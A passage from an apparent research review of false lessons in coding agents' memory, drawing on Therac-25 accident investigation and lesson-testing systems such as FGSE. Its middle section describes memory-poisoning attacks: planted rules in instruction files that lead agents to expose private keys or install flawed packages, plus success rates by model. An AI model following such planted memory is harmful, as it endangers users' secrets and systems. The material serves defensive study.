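Chen, Liu and colleagues traced 115 failures to memory in 3,420 runs (76 tasks, five systems, three histories and three repeats). This suggests that, on ordinary tasks the agent had reliably solved, memory visibly contributed to failure in roughly 3.4% of runs. The estimate covers one agent with one model and depends on the researchers' reading of each run. Most of the Claude models that Liang and colleagues tested with notes masked defects at far higher rates, because Liang's tasks were designed to make the lesson misleading.

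The percentage of failed tasks also doesn't measure how serious the failures are. A failed repair in a benchmark requires one more attempt, but the same kind of mistake in production could delete a database.

*VibeMemBench* (2026) comes closest to distinguishing lessons that name the wrong cause of a failure from advice that agents misapply. It uses 111 coding tasks, each chosen because a lesson from earlier work on the same project had helped a reference model. Those lessons raised the success rates of five other models by 0 to 4.5 points, and none of the gains was statistically significant. When four memory systems wrote and retrieved the lessons themselves, 11 of the 12 combinations of system and model did no better than the model alone.

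The researchers examined 231 cases in which an agent solved a task less often with one of these systems than without it. In 160 of them, the system had found relevant history but had lost the useful part or buried it. These cases included:

- 64 in which the agent received long stretches of old transcript that contained instructions from other tasks;
- 29 in which the system had made the fix too general;
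- 6 in which the system had recorded a symptom instead of the fix.

In another 31 cases, the agent failed even though the memory described the right repair. In the first group, deleting random lines from the transcripts helped almost as much as deleting the old instructions, so the transcripts' length probably did more harm than the instructions.

Overgeneralised fixes outnumbered recorded symptoms by about five to one, but the two together account for only 15% of the 231 cases. A program assigned the labels, and some of the failures will have happened by chance. Recording a symptom also differs slightly from blaming the wrong cause.

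*MemDev-Bench* has no category for false lessons. Its four patterns mostly describe sound experience used in the wrong place, but a memory with the wrong cause for a failure could have been counted under any of them. The available counts suggest that misapplied advice does more harm than misattributed causes, though nobody has measured the two directly. The balance could be different for a team that adds a rule after every mistake. Its files will contain more diagnoses of failures than these benchmark memories, which also record ordinary successful work, so there are more chances for a diagnosis to be wrong.

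## Memories planted by an attacker compared with honest mistakes

An attacker can also deliberately insert false or harmful content into an agent's memory, which is called memory poisoning. Some defences against memory poisoning also catch honest mistakes, but filters for malicious text mostly don't.

### How attackers reach an agent's memory

Attackers have three main routes:

- **Content the agent reads and saves.** A web page or document contains text that the agent copies into its own notes.
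- **Shared stores.** Several people or agents can add to the same memory, and one of them adds something false.
- **Copied instruction files.** A developer takes a CLAUDE.md or AGENTS.md from a public repository, or accepts someone else's change to one, without checking every line.

Early research assumed attackers had more access than this. *MemForm* (Pan, Shao and colleagues, 2026) describes the AgentPoison attack (2024) as inserting malicious records directly into an agent's memory or knowledge base.

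Studies disagree about how easily outside content gets into memory. *When Malicious Instructions Persist* (2026) hid instructions in otherwise harmless material, and on average they entered memory 66.9% of the time with Claude Code and 73.7% with OpenClaw, an open-source agent. But Gadgil, Alexander and colleagues (2026) tried such attacks on coding agents in early exploration for *Bad Memory* and didn't easily succeed. The first study's attack was designed to get instructions into memory, so its success rates don't show how often an ordinary malicious web page would work.

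A saved note's effect depends partly on how the agent loads its memory. *From Untrusted Input to Trusted Memory* (2026) found that Hermes, which loads its saved memory at the start of every session, was much easier to poison than OpenClaw, which has to search for saved memories. Claude Code also loads part of its memory automatically, but two agents are too few to show that loading alone explains the difference.

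### Planted instruction files in coding agents

Gadgil and colleagues tested Claude Code and Codex, assuming that the attacker already controlled a file in the user's workspace. This is realistic for a developer who copies a file from a stranger, but for most attackers, gaining that control is the hardest step. Each planted rule had one of three aims, and the user then made a harmless request. The table shows how often the agent did what the attacker wanted in ten trials.

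| Model | Expose a private key | Install a package version with known flaws | Recommend a credit card |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 80% | 100% | 10% |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 0% | 90% | 0% |
| GPT-5.2 | 30% | 0% | 40% |
| GPT-5.5 | 0% | 80% | 100% |

The package rule is the closest to an honest mistake because it gave an ordinary technical reason for using an old version, much like the invented note about the PDF library. Three of the four models usually followed it. GPT-5.2 never installed the package, but in one case it copied the rule into AGENTS.md and left the installation to the user.

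Refusing to follow a rule didn't always remove it from the file. In a test with three sessions in a row, Opus 4.7 never exposed the key, but the rule was still in the file at the end of all ten trials. When Opus 4.7 noticed the credit card rule, it typically warned the user and offered to delete the rule. If a rule stays in the file, a later session with a weaker model could still follow it.

Santos de Moura, Güler and Noller (2026), in *Security Impact of Coding Agent's Memory Files*, planted files with more general advice that presented removing defensive checks as good engineering practice. Claude Code with Sonnet 5.5 and another agent, OpenCode, with two other models then completed 36 C and C++ tasks. An attacker could plant such a file through a pull request. In this study, it was the only instruction file in the repository, which favours the attack.

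The files changed the share of secure solutions by between −8 and +6 percentage points, which is within the range expected by chance. Of 204 pairs of runs with and without a file, 30 differed in security, 15 in favour of the run with the file and 15 in favour of the run without it. With one run per task, the study could have missed a moderate effect.

It also found that an agent's suspicion of the file was a poor predictor of whether its code was secure. In 18 sessions, the agent called the file an attack in its reasoning, but it mentioned the file in its final message in only four of them. Compared with the runs without a file, three of the 18 solutions changed from secure to insecure, and two changed from insecure to secure.

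### Cases outside the laboratory

In the best-documented case with a coding agent, the security company Forever Security reported on 22 October 2026 that an AGENTS.md file in a customer's Downloads folder told agents to install a known malicious package. According to *A backdoored extension and malicious instruction files in AI coding tools* (2026), the file targeted Codex. David explains in *AGENTS.md in Downloads* (2026) that Forever Security stopped the agent before any code ran but couldn't find out how the file got there. In the company's tests, similar files also took control of Claude Code.

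Gadgil and colleagues cite two more examples. The security company Snyk documented a campaign in which malicious add-ons on ClawHub, a registry of agent skills, altered agents' memory files. Researchers at Cisco demonstrated a similar attack that used a software package to target Claude Code's memory. Anthropic has since blocked that method.

Advertisers use memory poisoning too. Microsoft (2026) found companies hiding instructions in "Summarize with AI" buttons so that a user's assistant would remember the company as a trusted source. Over 60 days, Microsoft identified 50 such attempts from 31 companies. The count includes attempts that may have failed, and the targets were AI assistants in general rather than coding agents.

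### Correct experiences that teach a false rule

An attacker can plant a wrong lesson without making a false statement about the task. *OEP* (Wang, Lou and colleagues, 2026) gave agents examples of unusual problems solved correctly by methods that fail on ordinary problems. Each example also described a disaster that would supposedly follow from using another method. The agents then reflected on these examples and wrote general rules for themselves.

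With GPT-4o and a memory system built on LangChain, a common toolkit for agents, accuracy fell from 92.9% to 38.6% on school mathematics problems and from 85.7% to 44.9% on medical questions. With GPT-5.4, a newer model, running in OpenClaw, accuracy on the mathematics problems fell from 98.9% to 28.6%.

On mathematics, the attack succeeded 14.6% of the time when the examples contained only problems and correct solutions, and 59.1% when they also included the imagined disasters. The examples were correct about the method but not wholly honest, because the attacker made up the danger. An honest postmortem of a serious accident similarly combines a fix that worked once with a vivid account of the damage. Wang and colleagues didn't test real postmortems, but their result is a reason to be careful with rules written just after a frightening failure.

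The attacker needs no more than an ordinary user's access, but the attack works only if the agent carries what it learns from one user into sessions with others. The attack was weak when most examples in a batch were normal and strongest when all of them came from the attacker. A busy shared agent would usually get a mix of both, so the main reported figures are close to a worst case.

*Poisoning Self-Evolving Security Policies in LLM Agents* (2026) describes a similar problem in a system that learns security rules. The system correctly recognises an attack but learns too broad a rule from it, and then also blocks legitimate actions.

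In some of their tests, Pan and colleagues used no false content and changed only which genuine records the memory kept. This made the models give the wrong answer in 52–84% of multiple-choice questions. The researchers used 1,016 simulated cases and six models, and counted only questions that a model answered correctly both without memory and with a sound memory.

The order of the records also mattered. DeepSeek V4 Flash still behaved correctly on 42.1% of the questions when the order was designed to mislead, compared with 77.5% when it was random. Few attackers could control what an agent's memory keeps or the order in which it processes records, but every memory system makes these choices itself, so the same errors can arise without an attacker. The random-order result is weak evidence of this, since some decline was likely anyway, because the researchers had selected questions that the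 model got right with the original order.

### Poisoned memory mistaken for a faulty model

When an agent misbehaves because of a false memory, investigators may blame the model. *The Misattribution Gap* (Ahad, Hossain and colleagues, 2026) studied this in a simulated system where three agents write business reports from a shared store of documents. The attacker could only upload one document, which many companies allow ordinary staff to do. The document looked like official policy and led the agents to include private identifiers in their reports.

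In five small models, the 65 documents that worked raised the rate of such violations by an average of 51 to 69 percentage points. Ahad and colleagues then took 64 of the resulting failures, all caused by a planted document, and applied three diagnostic methods from the Who&When benchmark:

- One method blamed the model in all 64 cases.
- One blamed memory in 32 cases and the model in 32.
- One answered "memory ambiguous" every time.

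The first result is a misattributed cause. If a company accepts it, the company might pay to retrain the model, leave the document in place and see the same violations again. Microsoft counted 31 companies that were planting memories, not victims of the practice, so its count doesn't support Ahad and colleagues' suggestion that 31 organisations are already caught in this loop.

Ahad and colleagues also argue that tests of the model alone can't settle the question, because a faulty model with clean memory could produce the same record of behaviour. The same argument applies to a false note the agent wrote in good faith. But for 59 of the 65 documents, the main model's written reasoning cited the planted policy, so an investigator who read the reasoning and then checked the store could have found the policy.

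A more reliable test was to remove one document at a time and run the system again. This test found the planted document in 21 of the 24 cases where the violation could be reproduced, and raised no false alarms in 14 clean cases. Cloos and colleagues used the same logic when they erased Agent 7's belief about towers, which no attacker had planted.

### How planted and honest errors differ

| | Planted memory | Honest mistake |
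|---|---|---|
| Source | An outsider, through a web page, shared store or copied file | An agent or developer, after real work |
| Wording | Anything from a blunt order to text that looks like policy | Usually ordinary advice, often with a reason |
| Frequency | Depends on whether anyone attacks the project | Can arise after any failure or routine repair |
| Detection | The origin or wording may look suspicious | Neither looks suspicious |
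| Repair | Delete the memory and close the route | Correct or narrow the lesson, then check what it influenced |

There is no good count of planted memories and honest mistakes in the same projects. Attack studies measure how often an attack works once someone attempts it, not how often people attempt it. Honest mistakes need no attacker, and in Liang and colleagues' experiments they followed from correct repairs. They are therefore probably more common in an ordinary project, but an attacker who plants a memory is more likely to be after something valuable, such as a private key.

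Testing for one kind of bad memory can miss the other. A team that tested Kimi K3 and Grok 4.7 only with instructions planted by an attacker would have missed the harm Nakayashiki found from lessons the models wrote themselves.

Honest mistakes and planted memories need different repairs because an honest lesson often contains something true, while a planted order usually has nothing worth saving. For example, a developer should narrow the rule about running every invoice-shop test one at a time instead of deleting it. Both kinds of repair can go wrong. *MemSecBench* (2026) lists corrections that leave the false content active and others that remove sound memories along with it. *Safety in Self-Evolving Agents* (Chen, Feng and colleagues, 2026) reviewed hundreds of papers and found little evidence on how to repair later memories influenced by a bad one.

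### Why filters miss a sincere false lesson

A filter for malicious text checks for things like harmful instructions, unsafe procedures and factual contradictions. The note "Run every test in this project one at a time" contains none of these, and it would be good advice in a project where all the tests share a file. Whether the note is wrong depends on the code and the tasks, so a filter can't detect the mistake from the note alone.

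Pan and colleagues' results fit this explanation. Without a defence, their attacks on DeepSeek V4 Flash succeeded 58.8% of the time on average. A keyword filter left the figure unchanged, and a model that judged the content lowered it only to 57.5%. The best of five defences lowered it to 50.6%, mostly by reducing the effect of misleading order.

In tests by Wang and colleagues, a similar judge cut the success rates of four older, cruder attacks to below 15%, but the attack built from correct solutions still succeeded 40.3% of the time.

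A stricter filter would also block good memories. One defence tested by Ahad and colleagues rejected eight of ten legitimate regulatory documents and still missed half of the planted documents.

### Defences that work for both

Some defences help only against attackers. A team can limit who may write to a shared store, and developers can avoid starting agents in a folder like Downloads. Ahad and colleagues labelled outside documents and removed certain instructions from them before the agents read them, which blocked 107 of 110 attacks. But a lesson from the agent's own work would be labelled as trusted even if it was wrong. An outside document can also lose its label when an agent summarises it.

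Defences that test what a memory does can catch both planted memories and honest mistakes. Wang and colleagues suggest that an agent should look for more varied cases before turning an experience into a general rule, which could expose a planted rule or an honest one that is too broad. GitHub has tried a different check on deliberately false memories, in which agents compare a memory with the code it cites.

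The best time to check text is before an agent saves it to memory. In *When Malicious Instructions Persist*, a defensive instruction greatly reduced how often agents saved malicious text but gave little protection once the text was in memory.

A team can test a memory already in use by removing it and rerunning the task. This test is harder to rely on when several bad memories support the same action, because deleting one leaves the others in place. *MemAudit* (2026) found that its audit worked well when planted memories were rare and less well once they reinforced one another. Honest but mistaken notes can build up in the same way through error reproduction.

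Santos de Moura and colleagues recommend reviewing instruction files as carefully as code and running security tests on what agents produce. In their experiment, 80–92% of solutions passed the ordinary tests with or without a planted file, so those tests alone would not have revealed which solutions were insecure.

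## The Therac-25 accidents and research on accident investigation

People preserved wrong lessons from accidents long before coding agents existed. One of the best-documented cases involves the Therac-25, a computer-controlled radiation therapy machine for cancer. Between June 1985 and January 1987, it gave six patients massive overdoses, and at least three of them died of complications. After the second overdose, the manufacturer, Atomic Energy of Canada Limited (AECL), settled on a cause it couldn't confirm. AECL's repair left the machine dangerous and made hospital staff less likely to suspect the machine.

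### A machine that relied on its software

In *An Investigation of the Therac-25 Accidents*, Leveson and Turner (1993) reconstructed the case from lawsuits and government records. The Therac-25 could treat patients with electrons or X-rays, and a turntable moved the right equipment into the beam for each. In electron mode, magnets spread the beam to a safe concentration. X-ray mode needed about 100 times as much current because the equipment in the beam's path absorbed most of the energy. A third position, used with the beam off, held a mirror for lining up the patient. If the machine fired with the turntable in the wrong position, the patient could receive a dangerously concentrated beam.

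An older model, the Therac-20, had independent circuits and mechanical locks to prevent this. AECL left many of them out of the Therac-25 and relied on software instead. Its 1983 safety analysis excluded programming errors, yet it put the probability of the computer selecting the wrong energy at 1 in 100 billion, without justifying the number.

### A cause that nobody could confirm

In July 1985, a patient in Hamilton, Ontario, came in for her 24th treatment. The Therac-25 stopped after five seconds and displayed "no dose". The operator pressed the key to proceed, as staff normally did, and got the same result four more times. An AECL technician later estimated that the patient had received 13,000 to 17,000 rads, compared with about 200 in a typical treatment.

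AECL couldn't reproduce the failure. Its engineers suspected one of the three microswitches that told the computer where the turntable was. They wired in the faults they assumed had occurred and found that a single faulty switch could give the computer an ambiguous position reading. AECL changed the design to tolerate one bad switch.

The test showed that a faulty switch could give the computer false information, but not that one had done so in Hamilton. AECL admitted to the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) that it "cannot be firm on the exact cause of the accident". But it told hospitals that the changes had made the machine safer by "at least five orders of magnitude", or 100,000 times. Leveson and Turner think a software error was the more likely cause, though nobody can now prove it.

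They suggest that AECL may have based the figure on how rarely a microswitch fails. That would be misleading because software faults could also cause overdoses. Suppose, for example, that in every million treatments, switch faults cause one overdose and software faults cause 99. Making switch faults 100,000 times rarer would lower the total from 100 to 99.00001, a reduction of only about 1%.

### The repair as evidence against the next overdose

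In December 1985, a woman treated in Yakima, Washington, developed parallel red stripes on her hip. The hospital's machine had received the new switch design in September. Staff considered a reaction to chemotherapy as a possible cause and X-rayed her heating pad to compare its wires with the stripes. AECL wrote that no malfunction could have caused the damage and that there had apparently been no similar cases.

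The hospital recorded the cause as unknown. Its physicist later explained that the staff hadn't believed an overdose had occurred because of the new safety devices, and quoted AECL's figure of five orders of magnitude. The lesson AECL drew from the Hamilton accident had made the next overdose harder to recognise.

After the Hamilton accident, AECL had told users to check the turntable's position by eye. This was a useful precaution, but AECL told them to return to normal procedures once it had changed the switches. In January 1987, it had to ask users to make the same check again.

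Meanwhile, AECL put off changes that didn't depend on the microswitch theory. In autumn 1985, a consultant and Canada's radiation regulator both recommended a separate sensor for the turntable. The regulator also wanted dose malfunctions to end the treatment, so that operators couldn't press a key and continue. AECL reduced the permitted retries from five to three and did not add the sensor until 1987.

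### Two software errors

In March 1986, an operator in Tyler, Texas, typed "x" for X-rays by mistake and changed it to "e" for electrons. The machine stopped with the message "Malfunction 54". She pressed the key to proceed, and it stopped again. The patient died five months later. AECL's engineers tested the machine for a day without reproducing the message. They said an overdose was impossible and suggested an electrical fault. An independent firm found none, so the hospital put the machine back into service on 7 April. Four days later, it gave a second patient a fatal overdose.

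The hospital's physicist, Fritz Hager, then worked with the operator until they could reproduce the message. Leveson and Turner explain that the message depended on how fast she typed. The software took about eight seconds to set the magnets and could miss any correction made in that time. When it missed one, the turntable moved to the electron position while other settings stayed on X-rays. AECL's engineer couldn't reproduce the error until Hager explained that the typing had to be fast. Tests at a slower speed would have made the machine look safe, however many were run.

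AECL first wrote to users, telling them to remove the cap from the cursor-up key and tape over its contacts. The FDA objected that the letter gave no reason for disabling the key and didn't describe the defect or its dangers. In September, AECL claimed that its latest plan would improve safety by "many orders of magnitude".

In January 1987, before AECL had installed those changes, the Yakima machine overdosed a second patient because of a different error. The software used a counter to decide whether to check the turntable, and zero meant no check was needed. The counter could only go up to 255, so it returned to zero on every 256th pass. If the operator pressed "set" at that moment, the software skipped the check. An FDA official thought the same thing had probably happened in Hamilton.

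AECL finally added a circuit that shuts off the beam after one excessive pulse, an independent turntable sensor, and a hardware lock. These protect the patient whichever part of the software fails. The Therac-20's software had the same editing error as the machine in Tyler. At the University of Chicago, students' typing mistakes sometimes triggered this error and blew fuses, but the machine's protective circuits kept the beam off.

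### Finding what you look for

AECL's investigators assumed that the hardware was at fault and investigated only the hardware. Their assumption was hard to disprove because software acts through switches and motors. Leveson and Turner wrote that "a software error can always be attributed to a transient hardware failure". An investigator may not be able to tell the two apart unless the machine records what the software was doing.

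The safety researcher Erik Hollnagel calls this kind of problem "What-You-Look-For-Is-What-You-Find". Reiman and Rollenhagen use the phrase when discussing why even major accidents don't always overturn mistaken ideas about safety. Once people know what happened, they can often explain it to fit what they already believed.

In the popular "five whys" method, the investigator asks why the accident happened, then asks why about each answer, usually five times. This makes it easy to stop at a convenient cause. NHS England and NHS Improvement's *Using five whys to review a simple problem* (2022) recommends the method only for a "very superficial review" of simple problems, and not as a key technique for investigating incidents in complex systems.

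The remedies for the Hamilton accident depend on the first answer. One possible chain traces the accident to the beam firing with the turntable out of place, then to the computer misreading the turntable's position, and then to a failed switch. The remedy is a better switch. Another traces it to the operator repeatedly pressing the key to proceed, then to the screen showing "no dose", and then to the machine's inability to measure an overdose. The remedies are a better dose monitor and no option to continue. The second chain is better supported because it doesn't rely on a guess that a part had failed. But neither chain includes the fact that AECL had left out the older machine's hardware protections.

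### How knowing the outcome changes the evidence

Hindsight bias adds to the problem by making warning signs look clearer than they were. In *Hindsight ≠ foresight*, a reprint of a 1975 paper, Fischhoff (2003) gave Israeli students short descriptions of real events, such as a war between Britain and the Gurkhas of Nepal. Some students were also told an ending, usually a false one. All of them then estimated how likely each of four endings had been.

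Students who were told an ending rated it more likely in all 24 comparisons, by an average of 10.8 percentage points. In one group, the estimate for a British victory rose from 33.8% to 57.2%. When Fischhoff asked other students to answer as if they didn't know the ending, the average increase was still 9.2 points.

The ending also changed which facts seemed important. Students read that British officers had learned caution only after sharp defeats. Those who thought Britain had won rated this fact 5.78 out of 7 for relevance, compared with 4.11 for those who thought the Gurkhas had won. An investigator who knows that a machine killed someone may similarly give great weight to an error message that operators saw every day without harm.

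FORRT's *Hindsight is not equal to foresight* lists one successful replication of Fischhoff's experiment, with 890 participants, and two failed ones. The size of the effect is therefore uncertain, and Fischhoff's results don't show whether language models have the same bias.

### Superstitious learning

People can also draw a false lesson from success. Levitt and March (1988), in *Organizational Learning*, use the term superstitious learning for cases where people feel strongly that they have learned something but have misunderstood how their actions affected the outcome. This is especially likely when outcomes hardly depend on what anyone does. An organisation that succeeds at almost everything becomes attached to whatever it did early on, while one that fails at everything keeps changing its methods without finding one that works.

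The Therac-25 worked properly in almost every treatment. The Tyler hospital had treated more than 500 patients before its first accident, so a quiet period after a repair was weak evidence that the repair had worked. The six known overdoses happened over about 19 months. If they had occurred at random at that average rate, three months without an accident would have followed a useless repair about 40% of the time. The first Yakima overdose happened roughly three months after the microswitch repair.

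A needless rule in an agent's memory can gain false support in the same way. Levitt and March also note that an organisation's routines preserve "the lessons, but not the history". Newcomers follow a routine without having seen the events that led to it, much as a new agent session loads a note after the transcript it came from is gone.

They add that frequent small changes can produce random drift, because each change alters the situation before anyone has learned enough from the last one. An agent that revises its notes after every task runs the same risk.

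### Root cause analysis in hospitals

Many hospitals investigate serious incidents with root cause analysis, a family of methods for working out how and why an incident happened and how to prevent another. *The problem with root cause analysis* (Peerally, Carr and colleagues, 2017) describes a hospital where a surgeon put the wrong lens in a patient's eye. There were two lenses in the operating room, and an assistant had brought in the wrong one. After an investigation, the hospital wrote a protocol that made the surgeon responsible for choosing the lens. It also provided training, improved its documentation and put up a poster about double-checking. A year later, another patient got the wrong lens, this time chosen by the surgeon.

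Peerally and colleagues object to the name "root cause analysis" because it suggests that an incident has only one cause. They also found that hospitals often have local staff without specialist training investigate incidents, examine each incident in isolation and choose weak remedies such as reminders. Estimates of the share of recommended actions that hospitals carry out range from 45% to 70%.

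Even so, they call the method promising and blame many of its failures on how hospitals use it. They recommend trained investigators, more involvement of patients and families, and comparisons across many incidents. Other researchers still defend its use in hospitals. *Hospital managers' experiences of conducting a root cause analysis*, for example, describes it as essential for patient safety.

There is little evidence on whether these investigations prevent repeat accidents, and according to *Rebuilding trust in just culture*, researchers haven't studied their effectiveness rigorously. The second lens error shows that an investigation can fail, but not how often investigations succeed. Their success rate is hard to measure because serious incidents are rare and a hospital can't know what would have happened without the investigation. The criticism that many investigations lead to weak remedies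 is therefore better supported than the claim that investigating is useless.

### Barriers before reminders

Safety specialists rank corrective actions by how much they depend on people remembering to do the right thing. *Our first review* (Kwok, Mah and Pang, 2020), for example, graded recommendations from 43 public hospitals and institutes in Hong Kong as strong, medium or weak. The table applies this kind of ranking to the Therac-25 and to a coding agent that might delete a company's data.

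| Strength | How it works | Therac-25 | Coding agent |
|---|---|---|---|
| Strong | A technical barrier stops the harm, whatever anyone does | A circuit shuts off the beam after one excessive pulse | The agent's login token can't delete storage |
| Medium | A check or clearer design makes mistakes easier to catch | Clear messages replace numbered malfunctions | A second person has to approve each deletion |
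| Weak | Someone has to remember an instruction | Operators look at the turntable before treatment | A line in CLAUDE.md forbids deletions |

A fix that ranks high in this ranking can still fail if the diagnosis is wrong. AECL's new switch design was a technical change, so it would rank above a poster, but it addressed only one suspected cause of overdoses. The circuit that limits the beam works better because it guards against overdoses regardless of their cause. Similarly, a token that can't delete storage protects the data whether a coding agent misread its instructions, guessed or followed a bad note.

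A barrier also has to be independent of the thing that might fail. In *The Therac-25*, a retrospective written 30 years after the accidents, Leveson warns that software often controls even the remaining hardware backups. A safety hook has a similar weakness if the agent can edit the file that defines it.

### Examining the whole system of controls

Leveson and Turner argue that attributing an accident to a single cause is usually a serious mistake. Leveson later developed this view into STAMP (Systems-Theoretic Accident Model and Process), which treats safety as a matter of control. Equipment, operators, managers and regulators each have to keep some part of the system within safe limits, and they need accurate information to do it. After an accident, the investigator asks why each of these controls failed to prevent it.

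IChemE, the Institution of Chemical Engineers, has published a similar argument that simple chains of cause and effect no longer suit modern process plants. In the Therac-25 case, several controls failed because the people or devices responsible for them had bad information:

- **The dose monitor.** The radiation detectors couldn't handle the concentrated beam, so they reported a low dose during an overdose.
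- **The operators.** They saw malfunctions constantly, as many as 40 on some days at one clinic, and the manual didn't explain the codes.
- **AECL.** It had no procedure for following up reports of accidents. According to Hager, its staff said after the first Tyler overdose that they knew of no others, although AECL had investigated Hamilton eight months earlier.
- **The FDA.** US hospitals didn't have to report injuries to manufacturers. A government study estimated that the FDA heard about less than 1% of deaths, serious injuries and equipment malfunctions in hospitals.

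Fixing the typing error would have left all four problems in place. But such a broad investigation takes much longer than asking why five times. It also produces a list of changes for different people to make, which doesn't fit easily into one line of an instruction file.

### What applies to coding agents

Most of the mistakes in the Therac-25 case didn't require bad motives, so agents can make them too. An agent can accept a plausible cause without testing it, look only where its tools or instructions direct it, or treat a lucky success as proof. It can also leave out doubt when it shortens an explanation, as AECL did when its letters to hospitals omitted the doubt it had expressed in its report to the FDA.

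The preference for weak remedies probably applies to coding agents as well. Peerally and colleagues note that many causes lie with equipment suppliers and others outside a hospital's control, so the hospital changes what it can. A coding agent can nearly always write itself a reminder, but it often can't narrow a token's permissions or move a backup. After an accident like the one at PocketOS, the easiest lesson for the agent to save may be the least effective at preventing another.

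Other findings depend on human motives. Hospital staff may soften a report to protect colleagues, and investigators may stop at what Peerally and colleagues call "a cause of mutual convenience". Levitt and March describe leaders who take credit for successes and blame failures on others. An agent has no career or lawsuit to worry about, and may even accept too much blame if the user seems to expect a confession. But the developers who review its notes and the company that supplies the agent can still have these motives.

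It is less clear whether hindsight bias applies to agents. It could, because an agent that writes a lesson after a failure already knows the outcome. In a related study by Fischhoff and a colleague, people misremembered their own predictions about President Nixon's visits to China and the Soviet Union. With an agent, anyone can look up what it knew and expected before the failure, as long as the trajectory still exists.

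Agents can also repeat a failed task far more easily than a hospital can repeat a treatment, but this helps only if the rerun includes the condition that caused the failure. AECL's engineers tested the Tyler machine for a day without typing fast enough to reproduce the failure. An agent investigating the two invoice tests that share a temporary file could likewise run each test alone a hundred times and see it pass every time.

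## Systems that test a lesson before saving it or trace it to its source

Many memory systems for agents save a model's explanation of a failure without testing it, much as AECL blamed a faulty switch after the Hamilton accident. The systems in the table add a check, and which wrong lessons they catch depends on when they check and what they compare the lesson with.

| System | When it checks | What it compares the lesson with |
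|---|---|---|
| Falsification-Gated Self-Evolution | Before saving the lesson | The results of trial tasks |
| WikiTrace | During a later task, if the lesson seems doubtful | The run that produced the lesson |
| GitHub Copilot | During a later task, before using the memory | The current code |
| StateWise | Just before an action that changes something | The current state of the project, or the developer's answer |

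### A lesson written as a hypothesis

Tang, Gao and colleagues (2026), in *When Should Agents Remember?*, treat a lesson as a hypothesis that might be false. In their system, Falsification-Gated Self-Evolution (FGSE), a model turns each lesson into four parts. One of their examples comes from an agent that books flights:

- **Condition:** The user asks for a round trip and gives the origin, destination and dates.
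- **Change:** Before searching, select "round trip" and fill in both dates.
- **Expected effect:** The search includes an outbound and a return date.
- **Verifier:** A program checks the state of the booking database.

The system then temporarily gives the agent the lesson and compares its results on 40 trial tasks with and without it. Eight are target tasks, which meet the condition but differ from the original task. Sixteen are falsification tasks, which are designed to make the lesson fail. Many of these look like the original but require different behaviour, or fall just outside the condition. The other 16 are regression tasks, which the agent can already solve.

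FGSE saves a lesson only if it raises the agent's success rate on the eight target tasks by at least 3 percentage points and no more than 5% of the 16 falsification tasks fail. Solving one more target task with the lesson than without it is enough, since that is a gain of 12.5 points. The default settings allow no falsification failures, because even one would be 6.25%.

The table shows how a lesson about calendars changed. The first version was a rule to edit the existing event whenever a request mentioned "reschedule".

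| | Limit | First version | Narrower version |
|---|---|---|---|
| Average gain on target tasks | At least 3 points | 10.4 | 7.6 |
| Falsification tasks failed | At most 5% | 3 of 16 (18.8%) | 0 of 16 |
| Average loss on regression tasks | At most 1 point | 2.7 | 0.8 |

The first version also applied when the user wanted a second event, a cancellation or a different reminder. FGSE allows one attempt to narrow the condition if that would separate the failures from the successes. The narrower version applied only if exactly one event matched and the user explicitly asked to change its time. It passed, although its gain was about a quarter smaller than the first version's.

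FGSE rejected another lesson, which told the agent to trust urgent instructions in a tool's output. The lesson helped on several target tasks but failed 5 of 16 falsification tasks, and no narrower condition cleanly separated the safe cases from the dangerous ones.

### How many harmful lessons got through

With DeepSeek-V3.1, 3.6% of the lessons FGSE saved were harmful, meaning they made the agent do worse on tasks outside the trials. The rate with the same model was 7.9% for ACE, which keeps revising a written playbook. With GPT-4o-mini, the rate was 4.5% for FGSE and 8.7% for A-Mem. The highest rate in the comparison was 20.7%, for the chatbot platform Coze.

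In one run, FGSE saved 104 of 380 proposed lessons. It rejected another 101 that had met its threshold for gain on similar tasks, and those failed an average of 22.8% of their falsification tasks. A system that tested only for gain on similar tasks would have saved almost as many risky lessons as sound ones.

Tang and colleagues also removed or replaced one part of the system at a time.

| Version | Harmful saved lessons |
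|---|---|
| Full system | 3.6% |
| No attempt to narrow a lesson | 4.4% |
| No regression tasks | 8.1% |
| A model's judgment instead of a verifier | 9.4% |
| No falsification tasks | 10.6% |
| Ordinary notes instead of four-part hypotheses | 11.3% |

Asking a model whether a lesson looks sound let through more than twice as many harmful lessons as running the checks. This matters for coding teams that can't write a verifier for every lesson.

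The headline rate deserves some caution, partly because the main experiments used models from 2024 and 2025. A separate breakdown by benchmark gives rates below 3% for two sets of short programming exercises and 6.9% for SWE-bench Verified. The 14 rates in that breakdown average about 7%, twice the headline figure, so the two may not measure the same thing.

Sixteen trials are also limited evidence. A lesson that fails in 17% of similar situations would pass all 16 about one time in twenty. Ruling out a failure rate above 5% with 95% confidence would take 59 passes in a row.

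Chance can block harmless lessons too. Suppose the agent fails 5% of the falsification and regression tasks at random, whether or not it has the lesson. If the system runs each task once with the lesson and once without, there is about a 79% chance that at least one task will come out worse with the lesson, and one is enough to reject it. FGSE reduces this problem by using the same random seed for both runs where it can. But unreliable software tests often depend on timing, which a seed doesn't control.

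The invented notes about invoice tests show which mistakes the trials would catch. The note that attributes the failures to the new PDF library should fail, because the old version doesn't make the tests more reliable, though it could pass by luck if the system ran too few trials. The rule to run all 2,000 tests one at a time would probably pass, because it doesn't make any test fail and a verifier that checks only test results would miss the wasted time.

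### What the trials cost

Testing a proposed lesson on 40 tasks can take 80 runs if the system can't reuse earlier results, and one task can produce three proposed lessons. In Tang and colleagues' experiments, settings that balanced gain and harm well typically needed 20–40 verifier calls per proposed lesson. The reported experiments, including those on other systems, took about 555,000 model calls and 841,000 verifier calls.

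For a coding project, verification time depends mostly on how long the tests take. At 20 minutes per run, as in one of Khatri's projects, forty verifier calls would take over 13 hours if run one after another.

When limited to about eight trials, tasks designed to test the particular lesson exposed roughly twice as many bad lessons as randomly chosen tasks. FGSE also keeps monitoring lessons after saving them and stops retrieving those that repeatedly fail to produce their expected effect. Without this monitoring, the rate of such failures rose from 3.1% to 10.6%.

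### Looking back at the original run

WikiTrace, the system presented in *Don't Just Trust Your Memory*, doesn't test lessons before saving them. It keeps the evidence so that a later agent can check it. Anti-Persistence also keeps past runs but discards the lessons, whereas WikiTrace keeps both and links them in three layers:

1. **The lesson** explains what to do and when, and records whether the original run succeeded.
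2. **A summary** gives a likely explanation for that success or failure.
3. **The full trajectory** contains every action and observation, unchanged.

The agent starts each session with all the lessons and a list of the three most similar past runs. It is instructed to open the original run if a lesson lacks necessary details, comes from a failed run or conflicts with another lesson, and to look back at past runs whenever an action fails. The records are ordinary read-only files, so the agent can search them with the same commands it uses for code.

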